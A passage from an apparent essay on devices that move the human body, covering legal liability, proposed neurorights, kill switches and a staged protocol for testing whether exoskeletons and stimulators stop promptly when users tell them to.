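But a wearer who knew the device misfired could still be guilty because of an earlier decision to use it. In People v. Decina (1956), a driver who knew he was prone to epileptic seizures had one at the wheel and killed four children. New York's highest court allowed the prosecution to go ahead because he had chosen to drive. Someone who used a power saw while wearing a stimulator they knew was unreliable could face the same argument.

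Devices that finish a movement the user has begun are harder to classify. If Myo-Action completed a key press that the user had started and was trying to cancel, the muscle activity would be the user's own, but the final force would come partly from the machine. Carl's case is difficult for a different reason. The intruder influenced what he wanted, but Carl moved his own body, so the test of a voluntary act offers him little help. His position is closer to that of someone whose drink a stranger has spiked, and many legal systems have a separate defence for that situation.

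An injured person can usually seek compensation from the manufacturer. A new EU directive on product liability applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defects without proof of negligence. Courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. This matters for devices that move the body, because a victim could hardly reconstruct how a neural network processed someone's muscle signals. The directive excludes free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, so a person injured by a home-built stimulator might have a claim only against whoever built it.

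A log could change the outcome of such a claim. Without one, a manufacturer could argue that the user intended the movement, and the user could blame the device for a movement they meant to make. A record of the command, the software's estimate and the current would help settle the question, but it would also hold intimate data about what the wearer's body did all day.

### A kill switch for every system

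Mueller and colleagues' paper came out of a five-day workshop of 24 experts at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The experts wrote down 118 challenges and grouped them under technology, design, users and ethics. To make the final list, a challenge had to be especially relevant to computers that control bodies, critical for progress, still unaddressed and solvable within about ten years.

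One of these is the "right to object". The group wanted to protect people who do not want a machine to "fix" them or make their behaviour more normal. They give the example of a teenager who needs an exoskeleton to correct the way they walk but might stop wearing it because of stigma at school. They also worry that governments could misuse a system designed to prevent violence. Another discussion considered an exoskeleton that refuses an overweight user's clear request for help with walking because its software has determined that walking unaided would be better for them.

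The experts suggest building a kill switch into every system as a relatively easy first step. This is a good default for muscle stimulators, and few of the formal rules above go as far. It is harder to apply to powered legs and brain stimulators, where stopping suddenly can itself do harm. Some people also need help putting a device on or taking it off, as the workshop noted, so a switch may leave them stuck in a heavy frame that no longer moves.

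A switch also doesn't prevent other people from pressuring the user. The office worker whose employer disapproves of breaks can reach the switch, but needs employment law to protect them from the consequences of using it.

The proposals rest more on experience than on evidence. The workshop organizers invited people they knew or could find online, most of whom worked on interactive technology. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that future workshops could include specialists in rehabilitation, ethics and policy, and more people who are less positive about the field. They also admit that researchers, themselves included, often test prototypes only on people with typical bodies. A stop control that worked well in such tests might be useless to someone with weak hands or slurred speech.

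### Do people need new rights?

Some lawyers and neuroscientists want new "neurorights", such as rights to mental privacy and to freedom from manipulation of the brain. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. The recommendation is not binding, so workers could not enforce it against an employer unless their country wrote it into law.

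In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require that technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, with special protection for brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court enforced the amendment by ordering the US company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator, through a consumer headset. The headset only recorded signals, and the ruling did not address devices that stimulate the brain or move a limb.

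Critics such as the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argue that many proposed neurorights are poorly defined, and that a growing list of new rights could weaken the old ones. They would rather develop the existing rights to freedom of thought and to mental and physical integrity. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects both kinds of integrity, and ordinary civil law has long treated touching someone without consent as a wrong.

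The critics' argument that no new right is needed is most convincing for devices that move muscles and limbs, because the older law on touching already forbids a stranger to bend someone's arm. The case for more specific protection is stronger when stimulation changes what a person wants, because that law deals poorly with a change the person welcomes.

Neither side's preferred rights would specify how quickly a stimulator must stop. A standard that set a maximum stopping delay for each type of device and required a stop control the user can physically operate would give users more practical control than another declaration that their body is their own.

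## How to test whether a device defers safely

A maximum stopping delay protects users only if someone can check that a device meets it. A full test of deference must check that the device acts only with permission, stops when told, does so within the maximum delay and enters a safe state. No established test covers all of this. Mueller and colleagues still list the effects of a malfunction and the match between a computer's actions and the user's intentions as open questions.

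Engineers and statisticians have established methods for parts of the problem, such as injecting faults, simulating patients and calculating how many trials are needed to support a claim. The four measures and the staged protocol below are proposals that build on those methods.

### Four measures of deference

| What the test must establish | Measure | What testers count |
|---|---|---|
| The device does not act without permission | False actuations per hour | Unwanted movements during hours when the user wants none |
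| It stops when told | Missed stops | Share of stop commands after which the force continues past a limit set in advance |
| It stops in time | Time from command to loss of force | Time from the start of the user's command until the force on the body is gone |
| It enters a safe state | Harm after stopping | Falls, near-falls, dropped objects, pain or returning symptoms |

For a brain stimulator, "loss of force" would mean that the current has reached the level agreed for a stop.

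Testers should measure force where the device meets the body, because the software's commands may not match what the motor delivers. In *Offset-Free Patient-Torque Estimation for a Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, Cao, Tang and Li (2026) simulated an exoskeleton whose software limited its commands to 60 newton-metres, but the spring that drives the joint still delivered up to 73.

The average stopping time can be safe even when a few stops are dangerously slow, so the slowest stops matter more than the average. If the slowest of 59 independent stops takes 200 milliseconds, testers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops take no longer than that.

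A device that never moved would score perfectly on all four measures, so testers also need to report how often the device gave help the user wanted.

### Why accuracy misleads

Measured accuracy depends on how often the experimenter asks for a movement. Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025), in *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, tested a man with brain implants who clicked by attempting to move a finger. Each run had 40 trials in which he should click and 10 in which he should not. With his fastest finger, accuracy averaged 90.8% and the system detected 98.4% of the clicks he wanted, but its specificity, which falls with every false click, was only 73.3%. A system that clicked in every trial would have had 80% accuracy and zero specificity.

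Outside the laboratory, people spend far more time not using a device than using it, as *Automatic artefact removal in a self-paced hybrid brain-computer interface system* points out. Suppose a detector decides ten times a second and wrongly reports a command in 1% of its decisions while the user is idle:

10 × 60 × 0.01 = 6 false actuations a minute

A detector that makes 36,000 decisions an hour and wrongly triggers a movement in 1% of them will cause 360 unwanted movements an hour. If the user wants 20 movements in that hour, about 95% of the movements the device makes will be unwanted. To average only one unwanted movement an hour, the detector would have to wrongly trigger only once in 36,000 decisions.

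Real detectors can stop a device when the wearer doesn't want to stop. In *Brain-machine interface based on transfer-learning for detecting the appearance of obstacles* (2023), Quiles, Ferrero and colleagues built a system that reads scalp recordings ten times a second and stops an exoskeleton when the wearer wants to stop. In recordings from five people on a treadmill, the first version produced 31.8 false stops a minute. Adding a second neural network to check the first one's detections cut this to 3.9, or about one wrong decision in 150. With a real exoskeleton, the system made 3.8 false stops a minute for three healthy people and 7.7 for two patients with spinal cord injuries.

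Multiplying error rates is only a rough guide because errors tend to cluster, as with the Utah hand, where each decision shares five-sixths of its data with the next. The reliable method is to count false actuations over hours of ordinary activity, including talking, eating and daydreaming. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, recommends studying the cumulative risk of errors over periods from several hours to multiple days.

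A false actuation is also hard to identify, because nobody else can observe what the user wanted. *Self-Paced (Asynchronous) BCI Control of a Wheelchair in Virtual Environments* describes two ways to establish this. The tester can tell the user when to give a command, or the user can report whether each response was correct. The first method leaves out spontaneous decisions, and the second interrupts the user.

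*Associative cued asynchronous BCI induces cortical plasticity in stroke patients* describes a fairly quick way for patients to report correct detections. They raised their right index finger if the system had correctly detected an attempted movement and stimulated a nerve in the leg, and the researchers counted every other detection as false. A patient who forgot to raise a finger would make the device look worse than it was, which is safer than making it look better.

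### How many trials a claim needs

If a device misses a share *p* of stop commands, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent trials, with no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 72 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

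The Chicago study with planted errors had 72 trials in all. Even if a test of that size had no failures, one stop in 25 could still fail. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 trials if no stop fails and 473 if one does.

A device must be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One that misses 0.5% of stops has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Manufacturers may be tempted to repeat a failed test until the device passes, so they should set the number of trials beforehand and report every attempt.

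These figures assume that the trials are independent, which repeated trials on the same people are not. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. If ten people each do 30 trials and *r* is 0.1, the 300 trials count as only about 77 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 4%.

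A stop control sometimes works for most people but almost never for a few, perhaps because of a tremor or a weak voice. To detect this, the number of people tested matters more than the number of trials. Success with ten people cannot rule out that the control fails for up to 26% of users, however often each person repeats the test. People also react differently to the same error. DeLacey's *Even robots make mistakes* describes a study in which some exoskeleton users recovered their step quickly while others overcompensated with the hip or ankle.

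Testers need to measure false actuations over hours rather than trials. If none occurs in *T* hours, the rate is below about 3/*T* an hour with 95% confidence. Thirty hours without one would therefore support a claim of fewer than one every ten hours. A claim of fewer than one every thousand hours would take 3,000 hours without one, which is more than most laboratories can manage before a device goes on sale.

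### Injecting faults into a simulated exoskeleton

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a signal or component to see how the whole system responds. It is established practice in safety engineering, and the car industry's standard ISO 26262 requires it. *Model-based Fault Injection Experiments for the Safety Analysis of Exoskeleton System* (Fabarisov, Mamaev and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a computer model of EXO-LEGS, a powered exoskeleton for older people. Its motors at the hips, knees and ankles supply 30% of the power needed to walk.

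The researchers wrote a software block that sits between a sensor and the controller and can freeze a reading, delay it, add noise or flip bits in it. One fault can also trigger another. In the main experiments, the exoskeleton walked straight ahead for seven simulated seconds. At each step of the calculation, the right knee's angle reading had a 0.05% chance of freezing at its latest value. Whenever it froze, a second block set the knee's speed reading to zero for the same length of time, so the knee appeared to the controller to have stopped moving.

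Fabarisov and colleagues varied how long the fault lasted, first from 0.5 to 3 seconds and then from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds. They counted any joint movement outside the permitted range as a failure, because it could seriously injure the wearer. The knee's permitted range was from straight to a 90-degree bend.

The knee's angle differed from the intended one by about 3 degrees at 0.05 seconds, about 43 degrees at 0.5 seconds and about 77 degrees at one second. The controller could tolerate isolated freezes of up to 0.3 seconds, although some still pushed torque or speed above the level needed for normal walking. When freezes came in quick succession, it overcompensated, and the limit fell to 0.1 seconds. Flipped bits and single spikes did little harm.

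If freezes can recur, the device needs to detect a frozen knee sensor and enter a safe state within a tenth of a second, faster than the wearer could react. But the model included only the exoskeleton's rigid parts and joints, not a wearer who might stumble, resist or press stop. The researchers had not yet tried the faults on a physical exoskeleton. Testers could adapt the method to test deference by sending a stop command during each fault and measuring how long the device keeps applying force.

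Testers also need to push a device hard enough to trigger its safety software. In Cao and colleagues' simulated knee, the safety limits affected at most 0.1% of the controller's calculations in ordinary tests, so good results were almost no evidence that the limits worked. When the torque limit was lowered to between 40 and 20 newton-metres, the controller could not find a command that satisfied all its limits in 17.7% to 49.7% of calculations. The software then switched to a fallback, which drove the knee into its mechanical end-stop at up to 465 degrees a second. A simpler controller that only capped the torque never hit the end-stop.

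### What simulated users can and cannot show

Simulated patients are already an established tool for developing automatic insulin pumps. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* explains that they let researchers study lost sensor data, large calibration errors and communication failures that would be impractical or unethical to test on people. The FDA has accepted one simulator as a replacement for animal testing. Simulation can also be fast, and *Diabetes Technology* describes a simulator that runs a day of treatment in under two seconds.

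*Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) describes tests that combined simulated patients with faults based on real product recalls. The 882 runs covered every combination of 14 kinds of fault, nine pairings of start time and duration, and seven starting levels of blood sugar. Depending on the simulator, 33.9% or 39.3% of the runs led to dangerously high or low blood sugar. In one run, a false sensor reading made the controller deliver far too much insulin.

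A simulated user for testing a device that moves the body would need a goal as well as a physiology. The program could set that goal, change it at random moments, and add noise and delay to the user's commands. This proposed test would let the tester know exactly what the user wanted at every moment, which is not possible in tests on people.

The model must allow for voluntary resistance. Cao and colleagues treat a patient's spasms and deliberate effort as parts of the same disturbance. With an ordinary spring-like controller, a steady push of 15 newton-metres against the movement shifts the knee by 28.6 degrees. Their controller estimates the push and cancels it, leaving an error of 0.04 degrees. That is excellent if the push is a spasm, but a patient trying to refuse the movement could barely push the knee off its path. A test that scored only how closely the knee followed its path would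 reward the controller for overpowering the patient.

Simulation cannot show whether real people will notice an unwanted movement, remember the stop command or invent a reason for the movement, as some of the Chicago participants did. It also cannot show whether a strap hurts or a frightened user can reach the button. Cao and colleagues accept that testing comfort, safety and the recognition of intent requires human subjects.

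Even the simulated physiology soon becomes unreliable. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, simulated blood sugar followed a real patient's for about six hours and then diverged, because the model could not predict what the patient would do or eat. Simulated patients also spent 79% of the time in the target range, compared with 66% for real patients whose pumps used a similar method. In *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (2019), Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues at the FDA stress that a simulation's value depends on the credibility of its patient model.

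One way to check a model is to compare its predictions with measurements from people. *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) describes a controller that learned to help simulated people keep their balance. The researchers then had real people wear the exoskeleton on a treadmill that suddenly moved backwards, and compared the sensor signals and motor commands with the simulated ones. A similar test of deference would compare the model's predictions with how quickly people object and how hard they push back.

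### A staged protocol

The proposed protocol has five stages. A device moves to the next stage only after meeting limits the testers set beforehand, and returns to an earlier one if a later stage reveals an unexpected failure.

| Stage | What testers do | Established practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Run thousands of sessions in which the user's goal is known | Simulated patients for closed-loop devices | Users who refuse or change their minds |
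| Bench tests | Attach the real hardware to a dummy limb and corrupt its signals | Fault injection | A stop command during every fault |
| Healthy volunteers | Use forces that the volunteers can easily overpower | Imposed errors in research studies | Limits on missed stops and stopping time |
| Intended users | Include people with weak, slow or unreliable signals | Clinical trials | Separate results for each way of stopping |
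| After release | Monitor ordinary use for months or years | Reports of injuries and malfunctions | Rates per hour of use |

Every stage includes the same five challenges, because a device may handle each one differently in simulation and on a person:

| Challenge | Example | Response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The user cancels just after the movement starts | The force ends within the time limit |
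| Ambiguous command | The user says "help me" with two objects in view | The device asks what the user wants, or does nothing |
| Fatigue | The user gives stop commands at the end of a long session | The device meets the same limits as at the start |
| Lost sensor | A sensor goes silent or keeps sending its last reading | The device detects the fault and enters a safe state |
| Command the device judges unwise | The user turns off fall protection | The device may warn the user once, then obeys |

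The go/no-go trials with Myo-Action did not cover reversals, where a user decides to act and then cancels. To test these, testers should vary when the user cancels, since a device may stop after an early cancellation but not after a later one. They should report the share of successful stops for each cancellation time, so that users know when it becomes too late to cancel.

Bench tests should include sensors that stop sending data and sensors that freeze and keep repeating their last reading. Frozen sensors are harder to detect because that reading may still look plausible. Fatigue is difficult to simulate fully. A model can represent a weaker muscle, but a tired person may also speak less clearly or stop bothering to object.

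Testers can give the device an unwise command to check whether it respects the user's authority. A powered leg that briefly delays a stop in mid-step can still pass if the delay stays within the agreed limit. The device may also refuse to power a dangerous movement, but it should notify the user, and testers should count silent refusals as missed commands.

Researchers have already imposed faults on volunteers in experiments with powered knees. In *Compensating elastic faults in a torque-assisted knee exoskeleton*, Velasco-Guillen, Bliek and colleagues (2024) had ten people walk while a small motor changed the tension of a spring in the device to imitate a damaged part. Participants could clearly tell moderate faults from severe ones when the software did not correct for them, but not when it did. Ratings of comfort and trust did not depend directly on how much support the device gave, so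 testers shouldn't use trust ratings in place of the four measures.

Tests on the intended users should involve people whose data were not used to set the device's thresholds. Otherwise the thresholds may suit the participants better than they would suit other users. Tourk and colleagues followed this rule in the final tests of their ankle exoskeleton.

After a device is released, the number of reports alone is weak evidence about its safety. Zhou and colleagues found 1.62 million reports of adverse events involving glucose monitors and 1.11 million involving insulin pumps in FDA records from 2012 to 2021. They also found 92 recalls. They caution that the reports cannot show what caused the events. A device that recorded its hours of use, stop commands and stopping times would let the manufacturer calculate rates and spot a rise before many people were hurt.

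### Testing with people who cannot speak or push back

A person who can neither speak nor resist needs another way to stop the device, such as a brain implant, and testers should hold that method to the same limits as a stop button. *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch-scan spelling* reports on a man with ALS who clicked by attempting to grasp. The system detected 97.8% of his attempts, with a delay of 0.48 seconds, and made about six false clicks an hour. That worked well for spelling, but a stop control with the same accuracy would miss about one command in 45. Stopping would also take longer than 0.48 seconds because the device's force takes time to fade after the click.

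Zou and colleagues' participant was faster, braking a simulated car with an attempted click in 290 milliseconds on average, although this too measures only the time to the click.

Scalp recordings avoid surgery but are currently much less reliable. In Quiles and colleagues' tests with two patients, the system stopped the exoskeleton correctly, with no false stop beforehand, in only 37.9% of attempts. The patients were also reacting to a laser line that represented an obstacle, and someone who simply decides to stop walking may produce a different signal.

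Another possibility is to detect the brain's reaction to a wrong movement. In the experiment behind *Advancing passive BCIs*, eight healthy volunteers wore a powered arm brace and tried to identify errors that researchers introduced. Healthy volunteers can confirm by hand that they noticed an error, which helps researchers train the detection software, but the software's accuracy with them may not carry over to someone who cannot move.

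Before each trial, a test for such users could record whether the participant chooses to allow or refuse the next movement. The participant would answer using eye movements or a slow communication aid, and the device would not receive the answer. In some trials, researchers should ask the participant to allow the movement at first and then cancel it. Healthy volunteers could try the procedure first, staying silent and keeping the limb limp so that they could stop the movement only with the special stop control.

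Testers should also disconnect the stop control during a movement. The device should then stop, because the user can no longer refuse. If a helper holds the button instead of the user, the measured stopping time must include how long the helper takes to notice the user's distress. If the device cannot meet the limits for a user with any available control, it should move that user only with a helper present, and only slowly and weakly enough for the helper to stop the movement in time.

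### Retesting after an update

An update can make earlier test results obsolete. The man with ALS used the same click detector for three months without retraining, but some brain-computer interfaces need retraining every day. Retraining every morning would leave no time for the full protocol. A quick check of ten stop commands would catch a broken control, but ten successes show only that the failure rate is probably below 26%.

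One practical reason to keep the stop control separate from the software that estimates intent is that a daily update to the software would then leave the control unchanged. Testers would still need to check how far the body moves before it stops. If the update doubles the speed of an arm from 100 to 200 degrees a second, a stop that takes 200 milliseconds lets the arm travel 40 degrees instead of 20.

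The proposed amount of retesting depends on what has changed:

- After any update, testers repeat the simulations and bench tests, including every fault that an earlier version failed.
- If the update changes how the device detects intent, they also repeat the idle hours and stop trials with intended users.
- If it changes the force, the speed, the stop control or the safe state, they repeat the whole protocol before release.

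Simulations make it easy to give the old and new versions exactly the same test. *EAST* (2026), a framework for testing AI-controlled robots, specifies each test by the type of safety problem, the fault and its settings. It also fixes the random seeds, which determine a simulation's chance events, so testers can reproduce a run.

Manufacturers can also replay users' recorded signals through the new software. This is quick and may reveal new false actuations, but the recordings contain users' reactions to the old version. If the new version had moved the arm differently, users would have responded differently.

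Users may also have adapted to the old version, for instance by learning how firmly to tense a muscle before a hand lets go. An update that improves the average result can make the device worse for someone who relied on that habit. The manufacturer should therefore let users return to the previous version unless it is unsafe.
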